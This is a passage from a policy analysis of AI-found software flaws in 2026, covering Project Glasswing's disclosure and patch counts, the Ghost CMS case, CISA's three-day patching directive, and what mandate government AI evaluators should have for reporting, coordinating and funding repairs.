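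The Act's reporting duty may also not cover a break-in that only exposes passwords, because the Act defines a serious incident by harms such as serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models goes further and asks companies to send a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach.

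### After the letter

As of November 2026, no government appears to legally require air-gapping for cyber-capable models. The main change came from a developer, OpenAI, which announced a ban on live internet access during training. The announcement came ten days after the letter. The ban falls short of a strict air gap and applies only to OpenAI.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September that he had spoken with his G7 counterparts about a "technology stability board" to evaluate AI models, according to Global News. Such a board could develop into the scientists' international body. A G7 board could cover the American developers behind most of the known incidents, if Washington agreed, but it would leave out China, whose companies produce some of the strongest open-weight models.

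## From a flaw found by AI to a repaired system

Air-gapping one model doesn't repair the software flaws that other models or human attackers can still find and use. To repair a flaw, someone has to confirm that it is real and report it to the software's maintainers, the maintainers have to write a fix, and every user has to install it. AI made finding flaws much faster in 2026, but these later steps still depend mostly on people.

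### One flaw from report to repair

Ghost is open-source software for publishing blogs and news sites. In February 2026 Claude found a flaw in it that let strangers read a site's database without logging in. Anthropic's public record of the case, *ANT-2026-69D8H6RP · tryghost/ghost*, shows that a researcher who had checked the flaw himself reported it on 15 February, and that Ghost's maintainers acknowledged it the same day. The record dates the patch to 16 February, while a press report, *Ghost CMS SQL injection flaw exploited in large-scale ClickFix campaign*, dates the repaired version to 19 February, four days after the researcher reported the flaw.

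Many site owners never installed the new version. SecurityWeek reported that attackers stole administrator keys from unpatched sites and used them to insert malicious code into articles. By 26 May, more than three months after the fix, the security company Qianxin had identified over 700 affected domains, including those of universities and financial technology companies, according to ThaiCERT's *Critical SQL Injection Vulnerability in Ghost CMS Exploited to Inject Malicious Scripts* (2026).

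One file used in the attacks has a creation date of 16 February, the day of the patch. Attackers can forge such dates, but a start that early is plausible because anyone can compare the old and new versions of an open-source program to see which lines of code the patch fixed.

| Stage | Who acts | Time in the Ghost case | Common causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming the flaw | A researcher or security company | Same day | Too few people who can reproduce and rate flaws |
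| Telling the maintainer | Whoever found the flaw | Same day | Maintainers who can't take more reports |
| Writing and testing a fix | The maintainer | About a day | Volunteers' limited time; fixes that break something else |
| Releasing it | The maintainer | Up to three more days | Fixed release schedules |
| Installing it | Every operator | Over three months at some sites | Owners who don't know about it or can't risk an interruption |

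Some fixes pass through another company before they reach an operator. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library built into billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. The library's maintainers have fixed it, but each device's manufacturer has to add the new version to its own software before the owner can install the fix.

Coordinated disclosure keeps the flaw private until a fix is out. By convention, the finder publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The deadline pressures maintainers who might otherwise ignore a report, and the wait after a patch gives users time to install it.

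### What Project Glasswing found

Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, with partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft. The partners received access to Claude Mythos Preview, then unreleased, to look for flaws in important software. In a 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. One partner, the internet services company Cloudflare, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical.

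Nobody has published how many of the partners' flaws are now fixed. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repair their own products quietly.

The best result reported for a single product comes from Mozilla. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox 150 browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Mozilla had earlier asked Anthropic to send its findings in bulk without checking each one. Anthropic sent 112 reports, and Mozilla fixed most of the reported problems in Firefox 148. Unlike many volunteer projects, Mozilla employs people who know the code and can sort through unchecked reports.

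For other open-source software, the table compares the counts that Anthropic (2026) published on 22 May with the latest counts, from the dashboard it updated on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed by human reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
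| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

Between the two dates, reported flaws grew by 3,491 and patched flaws by 532, so new reports outpaced patches by more than six to one. Maintainers fixed about 100 flaws a month, or roughly 3 per cent of those waiting at any time. In the earlier calculation of what a head start over open-weight models is worth, the slowest patching rate was 2 per cent a month, which left most flaws open even after 22 months.

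That comparison is a little unfair to the maintainers. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public ledger listed about 2,300 reported flaws in early September, so more than half of the 5,087 seem to have been added in the two months before the November count. Many patches may still be in progress. Anthropic also says it may miss patches that maintainers release without an announcement.

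### Why so few are fixed

Much of the delay comes before maintainers learn of a flaw. Six outside security companies reproduce the flaws for Anthropic, rate them and write the reports. By November they had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates, about 17 per cent. Anthropic calls this human review "the rate limiting step". Fewer than a third of the 6,009 confirmed flaws had gone to maintainers after review. Some of the rest were already known, but Anthropic says it and its partners haven't had the capacity to report many others.

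Anthropic has tried to get round this by sending unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them. These make up 3,225 of the 5,087 reports. In October it also opened the OSS Scanner, a service that lets open-source projects request a scan and check the findings themselves. Both measures move the work of checking to the maintainers. Several maintainers had already told Anthropic in May that they were severely overstretched, and some had asked it to slow down.

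Anthropic said in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a high- or critical-severity flaw. That average presumably covers only the flaws already patched by then, 75 of the 530 reported. The eventual average will probably be longer, because the quickest repairs come first.

Companies can move faster with their own code because they don't have to report flaws to a volunteer and wait for an answer. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, used a public model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says the company will gradually move its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches installed.

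### The argument over the counts

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity, counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them after early September. The dashboard shows 629, and Cornelißen traced the difference to how each figure is measured. The ledger marks 217 findings as "fixed", while the dashboard's figure includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The larger number is the better guide to repairs, although both are small compared with the number of reports.

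Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. So the ledger's 1,654 duplicates aren't evidence for Garrity's further claim that other people are finding the same flaws first while Anthropic's reports wait. The duplicates did waste maintainers' time, though, because many of the flaws Anthropic had reported turned out to be duplicates. Removing them lowered Anthropic's November totals.

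Anthropic's claim that 94.2 per cent of reviewed findings are real has limits too. It applies only to the 17 per cent of findings that the security companies reviewed, and Anthropic gave them the most serious-looking ones first, so the rest may be less reliable. The percentage also counts flaws that someone had already reported or that the maintainer is unlikely to fix.

The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had a different experience. In May Daniel Stenberg spent hours checking five supposedly confirmed findings from Mythos Preview, and only one was a vulnerability, of low severity. By November he had received 45 reports from Anthropic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Garrity gives the results for 34 of them. Stenberg had yet to assess nine. Of the other 25, he rejected 19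 as vulnerabilities, about three-quarters, and confirmed six as low severity. The two rates are compatible because the curl reports, according to Garrity, came from the OSS Scanner, which leaves the checking to maintainers. Curl is also an unusually well-examined program, so it has fewer serious flaws for a scanner to find.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. Publishing details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers, so Anthropic instead publishes a *hash* of each finding, a short fingerprint like those used in digital signatures. The hash lets outsiders check that Anthropic hasn't rewritten a finding, but they can't tell whether the flaw matters until the details are published.

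### Shorter deadlines for maintainers

Anthropic will soon give maintainers less time to patch flaws. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company aims to share details of critical and high-severity flaws 30 days after reporting them, and of other flaws after 45 days, unless a patch comes first. For flaws that attackers are already using, the target is seven days. The new limits apply to flaws reported from 1 January 2027, and the 90-day limit covers earlier ones.

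A shorter limit makes sense if attackers with similar models will soon find the same flaws, because secrecy then protects users for less time. But if maintainers keep fixing only a few per cent of waiting flaws each month, a 30-day limit would make many flaws public before anyone had repaired them. However, Anthropic may grant a 14-day extension to a maintainer who is making progress, and it promises to agree on a manageable pace before sending one project a large number of reports.

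The curl project has responded to the volume of reports by handling fewer of them confidentially. Since 26 October it has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, according to Cornelißen. This saves work, but a reporter who underrates a serious flaw could reveal it to attackers.

### How late patching adds up

The last stage, installation, can leave far more systems exposed than a slow maintainer does. Suppose a maintainer releases a fix on day 0 and attackers have a working attack on day 2. Of the 1,000 sites that use the software, half install the fix on day 3 and half on day 30. The first group is open to attack for one day and the second for 28 days:

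500 × 1 + 500 × 28 = 14,500 site-days at risk

If all 1,000 sites patched on day 3, the total would be only 1,000.

The late half accounts for nearly 97 per cent of the exposure. If the prompt half patched a day sooner, the total would fall by 500. If the late half patched on day 16 instead of day 30, the total would fall by about half, to 7,500. Helping the slowest operators therefore reduces exposure much more than speeding up the quickest.

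Faster attacks raise the minimum exposure. If an attack is ready on day 0, as may have happened with Ghost, even 1,000 sites that all patch on day 3 would be exposed for a total of 3,000 site-days. To reduce this exposure further, an operator has to disconnect the software or block access to it until the patch is installed.

### The three-day deadline in the United States

On 10 June 2026 CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to deal with the most dangerous flaws within three days. Earlier deadlines had averaged two to three weeks, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). The directive followed an executive order on AI that President Trump signed on 2 June, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Orders Agencies to Update Their Vulnerability Management Policies*.

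The deadline is official policy but isn't yet in force. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reported that agencies have 180 days to start meeting the new time limits, which takes them to 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, set the same date for its matching rules.

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the directive itself, bases the urgency of a repair on four questions:

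- Can people outside the organisation reach the vulnerable system?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of those that attackers are known to have used?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for every flaw listed in CVE, the standard public list of known flaws. Each agency has to answer the first question about its own systems.

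Press accounts differ on which flaws fall under the three-day limit. CyberScoop gives the example of a flaw that meets all four criteria, while Federal News Network reports that three are enough. *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026) gives examples from CISA's chart that fit both accounts. A known-exploited flaw on a publicly reachable system must be dealt with in three days, including weekends, if attackers can automate the attack or would gain total control. Other flaws get 14 days, 60 days or until the system's next upgrade.

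Instead of patching in that time, agencies can disable the vulnerable system or take it off the internet, according to Satter's (2026) *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*. This makes isolation a temporary substitute for a patch that doesn't exist yet or that the agency hasn't tested. In the most severe cases, agencies also have to look for signs of an earlier break-in, because a patch generally doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*.

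The limit is strict by current standards. CISA officials cited figures from the telecommunications company Verizon, which found that organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. The median time for a full fix was 43 days, about 14 times the new limit.

However, few flaws would fall under the three-day deadline. At one large agency, CISA found that 1 per cent of flaws needed attention within three days and more than 60 per cent could wait for the next upgrade. Chris Butera of CISA therefore expects the directive to add no work overall. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can all meet the deadline. In TechTarget's *What CISA's new remediation directive means for CISOs*, the analyst Erik Nost predicts that smaller agencies will struggle because usually only large organisations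 have the necessary staff.

Relying on known attacks is a more basic weakness. In the example of the 1,000 sites, suppose CISA confirms the first attacks and lists the flaw on day 5. If the three days run from the listing, an agency has until day 8, six days after the attack became available. If Federal News Network's description is right, a flaw that meets the other three criteria could qualify sooner.

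The directive doesn't bind water or electricity companies, but AFCEA reported that CISA "strongly encouraged" the owners of critical infrastructure to follow it. Garrity told CyberScoop that India and the United Kingdom have issued similar guidance.

### Patching everything sooner or the worst flaws first

Anthropic and CISA give somewhat different advice. Anthropic wants software developers to release fixes more quickly and operators to spend less time testing and installing them. CISA tells agencies to concentrate on the most dangerous flaws and put off the rest. An organisation with plenty of staff could follow both sets of advice, but a hospital with two technicians has to choose between them.

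The case for choosing which flaws to patch rests partly on how few of them attackers ever use. Garrity has traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic's findings and knows of attacks on only two of them, including the Ghost flaw. This evidence is limited because attacks can go unnoticed, and attackers may not have had time to use flaws that became public recently. His company also sells data that help customers decide what to patch. Even so, installing hundreds of updates in a hurry is risky, since any of them could interrupt a service.

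Severity ratings alone are a poor way to choose which flaws to fix first. By May, people had assessed some of the findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, and 62.4 per cent of those were that serious. Cornelißen mentions an analysis in which maintainers rated 51.3 per cent of flaws high or critical, whereas Claude gave those ratings to 91.5 per cent, too many to help anyone decide where to start.

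An operator can better decide which flaws to fix first by considering what an attacker could reach through each one. A critical flaw on a disconnected machine may matter less than a moderate one in the gateway through which staff log in from home. Suppose that ten of the 500 late sites in the example control water treatment. If those ten patched on day 3, total exposure would fall by only 270 site-days, less than 2 per cent, but this might prevent most of the serious harm.

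This approach depends on knowing which ten sites matter and what equipment they have. It can also fail if an attacker combines several minor flaws, for example by using one to get into a network and another to gain administrator powers. AI makes such combinations more likely, because a minor flaw may be worth exploiting if doing so takes an hour of computing instead of a week of an expert's time.

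Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory. An operator who installs only the updates marked urgent will miss the fix, and an attacker may find the flaw by comparing the old and new code. Operators who routinely install every update are protected even if they never learn of the flaw.

The better policy depends largely on how much harm a faulty update could do. A browser or a blog can update itself, and its owner can usually restore the previous version if something breaks. A water treatment plant can't take that risk with its controllers, and some of its equipment will never get a patch, so it needs a short list of urgent repairs and strong boundaries around the rest. Most of the 700 Ghost domains were probably more like blogs than water treatment plants. Automatic updates in February would have protected them without their owners having to judge how serious the flaw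 was.

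## How far government evaluators should go into patching

Government evaluators test AI models before release, so they may learn of a software flaw weeks before most people can use the model that found it. Their main job now is to measure what models can do, and other agencies deal with flaws. A government could widen that job by having evaluators warn the software's maintainers, coordinate the response among its users, or pay for repairs.

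### What evaluators may do now

Britain's AISI can't demand access to AI models, but developers let it test them before release under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Its staff measure abilities such as hacking, try to get round the models' safeguards, and report the results. In December 2025 AISI published a review of two years of this work, which it presented as data for decision-makers rather than policy advice, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. AISI already helps developers repair weaknesses in their own models. To help repair the software those models can attack, it would have to deal with many more companies.

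The American evaluator, part of the Commerce Department, is much smaller. It was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research.

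CAISSI's independence is also in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The administration was also planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites The Information. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry, while others expect the move to bring the centre more attention and money. In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A legal basis would make it harder for a president to absorb or close the centre.

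*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, signed by President Trump on 2 June 2026) gives much of the work to other agencies. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA must develop a classified test of hacking ability, and the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

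The order bars the use of these provisions to create mandatory licensing, so officials can't use them to block the release of a model they find alarming. The order is narrower than a draft that Trump declined to sign in May, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects the new assessments may build on CAISI's existing ones.

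The order's section on testing doesn't cover what officials should do when a model reveals a flaw in someone else's software. The detailed testing framework might, but the White House finalised it in August and hadn't published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### Access that others can withdraw

Voluntary access proved unreliable for AISI in September 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving AISI access, although American evaluators had received it. Three weeks later, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models with AISI until US authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. However, AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

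The Telegraph reported that the administration reversed its request in October (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

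Evaluators may also have less time with each model. Ravindran and Joshi write in an opinion article in The New Indian Express that AISI's tests before release have reportedly shrunk from five weeks to five days. They don't name their source for the figure, so this is weak evidence. If the figure is roughly right, AISI has time to run prepared tests but little time to investigate anything unexpected.

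### The agencies that already handle flaws

In the United States, CISA is mainly responsible for getting flaws reported and repaired. Federal law allows its parent department to set policies for coordinating disclosure, as CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* explains. Anyone can report a flaw, even anonymously, through VINCE, an online platform that Carnegie Mellon University hosts for the agency. CISA then works with the affected companies so that everyone involved publishes at the same time. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* covers industrial control systems and medical devices, which AI evaluators rarely have experience with.

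CISA can order federal civilian agencies to patch a flaw, but it can only advise a private water company to do so. In November it gave the agencies three days to patch a flaw in Cisco's Expressway communication gateways, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Cisco Expressway Flaw Exploited in Attacks*.

Britain's NCSC also relies mostly on advice when it deals with private companies. In July it joined CISA, the NSA and agencies from Japan and the Netherlands in publishing *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide for organisations that receive reports of flaws.

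The June order also created Gold Eagle, an American clearinghouse for flaws, which opened on 14 July, twelve days after the order's deadline. A White House official promised that a team of industry and government engineers would "triage, prioritize and fix" flaws, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*. But the clearinghouse can't make companies fix anything. When it opened, the administration hadn't announced which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

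So far CISA has described a more modest service. Gold Eagle checks incoming reports, removes duplicates and opens a case in VINCE for those that qualify, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. This should save maintainers from reading the same report several times, but it does less to help them write fixes or to help operators install them. Experts interviewed in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) called the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

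### One flaw under four mandates

Suppose an evaluator is testing a model that its developer plans to release in six weeks. On an isolated practice network, the model gets into a server through a previously unknown flaw in a program that lets engineers log in to pumping stations from home. A company with five programmers maintains the program, and 400 water companies use it.

| Mandate | What the evaluator does about the flaw | What others still have to do |
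|---|---|---|
| Measure only | Records that the model got in | Discover the flaw again, then fix it |
| Warn the maintainer | Confirms the flaw and reports it privately | Write the fix, tell the water companies, install it |
| Coordinate | Also agrees a publication date and helps the water companies protect themselves beforehand | Write the fix and install it |
| Repair | Also pays for the work or sends engineers | Give permission and keep the water running |

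### Measuring and nothing else

The best argument for a narrow mandate is that measurement is difficult and few people can do it. AISI's trouble with its own live-internet tests in July suggests running them safely is already demanding. Evaluators are also more credible when they have no stake in the results. An agency that had to repair every flaw a model found might be tempted to test less thoroughly when overworked, or to exaggerate the danger when it wanted a bigger budget.

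Publishing scores for how well AI models attack industrial control systems would give water companies a reason to bring repairs forward before any attack. David Mussington, a former senior CISA official, wants a public test of this ability. In HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*, he reports that leading models completed an average of 1.3 of the 7 steps in realistic attacks. He wrote in spring 2026, before several stronger models came out, so the current average may be higher. He suggests that governments move from monitoring to active defence when models reach 4 steps.

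Mussington also warns that testing a model alone can underestimate what it can do. Researchers put a mid-range open-weight model inside a program that coordinated several agents, which found ten previously unknown flaws in Chrome, two of them critical. Google confirmed all ten. An evaluator with five days might not have time to build and tune such a program for each new model.

The main objection is that the evaluator would know about a security flaw affecting 400 water companies and do nothing about it. After six weeks, paying customers could use the same model to find the flaw. The test records would also contain a working attack, which the evaluator would have to protect from theft. The evaluator could leave reporting to the model's developer, since Anthropic and OpenAI already report flaws to maintainers, but the water companies' safety would then depend on a developer with a release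 date to meet.

Measurement also can't contain a danger that has already spread. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) argues that it isn't practical to stop sophisticated users from misusing models, partly because they can turn to open ones. He concludes that governments must also deal with the effects of misuse. For hacking, that means making the targets harder to attack.

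### Warning the maintainer

Under a duty to warn, the evaluator checks that the flaw exists in the current version of the program and sends the software company a private report. This might take two days for one flaw. The evaluator has a full record of how the model got in, which should help the programmers. It can also run the same model against the repaired version, since repairs sometimes miss part of the problem.

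The number of suspected flaws makes checking them difficult. If a test produces 200 and each takes four hours to check, the work takes 800 hours, or a full week for 20 people. They could continue after losing access to the model, because most flaws can be reproduced without it. But 20 people would be a large commitment for an agency with CAISSI's budget.

More reports also mean more work for companies that are already struggling. At a panel in June, Ari Schwartz, who manages cybersecurity services at the law firm Venable, described a software company that two years earlier had 50 serious flaws to patch across its products. Mythos was now finding 40 a day (transcript in Congressional Internet Caucus Academy, *AI Cybersecurity After the Executive Order*, 2026). Schwartz called this a 300-fold increase, which is about right if the 50 were a year's total. The company also had fewer staff than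 before. Open-source volunteers are overstretched too, and an evaluator that sent them hundreds of unchecked findings would do more harm than good.

Secrecy is easier to manage. Under the June order, the government's access to models comes with nondisclosure requirements, and reporting a flaw might reveal what an unreleased model can do. The agreement with the developer could let the evaluator report flaws in other companies' software without naming the model or describing the test.

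The evaluator can also avoid having to learn how water utilities work by filing the report through VINCE, where CISA's staff can find other affected products. This uses skills the government already has, and it gives the evaluator a clear stopping point if CISA has enough people to take over.

### Agencies that keep flaws for spying

The NSA defends American networks and also breaks into foreign ones, so it can gain from an unrepaired flaw. In the example, it might discover that a foreign government uses the same remote-access program. Telling the software company about the flaw would protect 400 American water companies but eventually close a way into that government's network. Britain has a similar conflict because the NCSC is part of GCHQ, its electronic intelligence agency.

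The United States has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies weigh whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. Much of the process is not public, so outsiders can't easily judge how well it works. The danger of keeping flaws secret became clear in 2017, when someone leaked a Windows hacking tool widely attributed to the NSA. Microsoft had released a fix a month before the leak, but the WannaCry malware later used the tool to spread through computers without the fix, including many in British hospitals.

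AI weakens the case for keeping a flaw secret instead of patching it. If one model found the flaw in a test, another country's model may find it within months. A flaw that several governments know about is a poor basis for spying, and leaving it unpatched exposes their own infrastructure.

The June order gives the NSA a central role in testing without explaining how it should handle this conflict. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu makes the related objection that the NSA's director both helps to set the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. She proposes assessments by federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which don't depend on AI developers for money. These centres already work for the agencies involved, so their assessments would be more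 independent of developers than of the government.

A civilian evaluator could avoid much of the conflict by reporting every confirmed flaw to the maintainer within a few days. If an intelligence agency wanted an exception, it would have to ask in writing, and someone outside the agency would decide. The rule would be least reliable when the NSA runs the test itself, because a civilian agency might never hear of the flaw.

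### Coordinating disclosure and early access

If the evaluator only warns the software company, the water companies may first hear of the flaw on the day the fix comes out, when attackers can start studying it too. Under a wider mandate, the evaluator or a clearinghouse would find out who uses the program and advise them to switch off outside logins until they have installed the fix. This temporary isolation could protect all 400 companies even if the programmers took two months to write the fix.

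Advance notice only works if recipients keep it secret, which becomes less likely as their number grows. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that in October 2026 details of a flaw called php2shell leaked a day early, and someone sent a batch of Linux flaws to a public mailing list instead of the private one. Labels specifying who may see a warning have no legal force. In 2018 a six-month secrecy agreement over the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws collapsed six days before its end. It still held fairly well for such a long agreement, and it gave companies nearly six months to prepare.

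A coordinator can reduce the risk by telling the water companies which function to switch off without explaining how the flaw works. But the warning would still reveal which program has the flaw, and an attacker could use a capable model to search for it. The coordinator's files are also a target. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that malicious actors may go after the sensitive data that the June order concentrates in federal systems.

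Coordination can also include giving defenders early access to the model. The first to get it were mostly large companies. Mussington notes that Project Glasswing's launch partners were all American and included no small water companies, rural electricity cooperatives or regional hospitals. He proposes reaching these smaller operators through the federal agencies responsible for each sector. Elizabeth Chernow of Comcast, which runs a large broadband network, told the June panel that AI companies shouldn't decide alone who gets early access. She wants a public framework that involves infrastructure operators, and Liu wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners. Comcast would probably benefit from early access itself, but published criteria would also let a small utility see why it had been left out.

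Access alone would do little for a water company with no security staff. Giving the model to a firm that looks after 100 such companies would help more, because the firm could check the same equipment at all of them. Kate Charlet of Google argued at the same event that defenders don't necessarily need the most advanced models to improve their security substantially. Water companies without security staff may benefit more from help using an older model than from early access to a new one.

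Companies will also share less if they fear lawsuits. An official told The Record that Gold Eagle relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Schwartz urged Congress to renew the act, and Prem Trivedi of the think tank New America called for strong liability protections for companies that disclose flaws. Such protection should probably cover sharing a flaw but not failing to fix it, or a company could report a flaw and then ignore it without being liable.

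CISA is the obvious coordinator, but it has lost much of its capacity. The Trump administration cut its staff by around a third in 2025, according to Crellin. By April 2026 its nominee for director had waited more than a year for the Senate to act, and the administration had proposed further cuts, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos*. The White House says Gold Eagle works with the government's "existing authorities and resources", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*. The Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse, requested no money specifically for it in the 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service.

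Even after these cuts, restoring CISA's staff would be cheaper than creating a second, weaker version of it inside an AI evaluator. CAISI is tiny and would have to build the contacts with software companies and utilities that CISA already has.

### What companies asked of governments in August

In their open letter of August 2026, OpenAI and more than 100 other companies asked governments to do much more than test models. OpenAI's text of the letter includes these requests:

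- share usable information about threats and concentrate on the most serious risks
- pay for cyber defence, starting with essential services that lack staff or money
- expand early-access programmes faster, especially for infrastructure suppliers
- give hospitals, water companies and local governments defensive AI, authorised testing and practical help through trusted security providers
- impose costs on attackers

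The signatories give no sum or deadline and don't mention government evaluators. They also ask AI developers to contribute significant funding and hands-on support, so they don't expect taxpayers to bear the whole cost. Many of them, including Cisco and IBM, sell security products or services and would gain from more public spending. But the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand gave a similar warning in June, saying that AI was transforming both attack and defence within months.

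Even if flaws are discovered faster, infrastructure operators can't install fixes at the same speed, since many plants have to wait for a planned shutdown. Months before the letter, Chris Grove of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks told Axios that patching the devices that run a cargo ship or a mobile phone mast isn't as simple as a software update.

The signatories partly accept this. Where a patch would disrupt an essential service, they advise operators to use other protections and check that they work. They also propose measuring progress by how many organisations have protection, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work. These are better measures than the number of flaws found, which can rise while water companies remain just as exposed.

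### Paying for repairs or carrying them out

Public money would help most with installation, where small operators fall furthest behind. Suppose a contractor needs two days to install and test the fix at each of the 400 water companies, at $4,000 per company. The total of $1.6 million is small compared with the harm from a serious attack on the water supply. But fixing this one flaw would take 16 per cent of CAISSI's annual budget, so the money would have to come from outside that budget.

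The June order does little to help with patching. It requires the White House budget office to look for existing grants that could support applicants "developing advanced AI vulnerability detection". That would pay for finding more flaws, but the shortage is of people to fix them. The order also tells CISA to make security tools and services easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to obtain, but provides no new money.

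If the government always pays for patching, software companies have less reason to write secure programs and utilities have less reason to replace old equipment. The government could limit help to operators below a certain size and require them to keep an inventory of their machines. It could also pay only after someone has verified the fix.

Sending government engineers to install patches is much harder to justify. Private companies or local authorities own most of the equipment, and they know which pumps they can safely stop. An evaluator's staff know AI models and may never have seen a pumping station. If they installed a patch that cut off a town's water, the operator would want the government to pay for the damage, while the government might blame the software company or the old pumps. An agreement on liability could settle that dispute, but it wouldn't restore the water. The operator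 should therefore decide when to install the fix, even if someone else pays for it.

An evaluator that repaired systems would also lose some independence, because it might be slow to report that its own repair would not stop a new model. Inspecting repairs made by others is a better use of its skills, since it can let the model attack a copy of the repaired system on an isolated network.

Government computers are the exception, because the state owns them and bears the consequences. Narayan said in October that two British government pilots had used advanced AI to identify more than 1,000 potential flaws and were working to shorten the time to patch them, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He did not say how many flaws had been confirmed or repaired, so the pilots are evidence that governments can search their own systems for flaws,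 but not yet that they can repair them quickly.

### Where the evaluator should stop

For the flaw in the remote-access program, the evaluator can reasonably stop soon after the warning. It confirms the flaw, reports it to the software company and to CISA (or the NCSC in Britain), and later tests the fix. CISA contacts the water companies and agrees a publication date. A separate grant programme pays to install the fix at water companies that can't afford it. This gives the evaluator a few extra days' work per serious flaw but doesn't make it responsible for thousands of private machines.

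The six weeks before release may still be too short. If the software company needs four weeks to write the fix, the water companies have two weeks to install it, and some will not finish before the release. Those companies could keep outside logins switched off and send engineers to the pumping stations, at some cost. The developer could also delay the release or restrict the model's hacking abilities for longer. The evaluator could recommend a delay, but the developer could refuse under the current voluntary arrangements in both countries.
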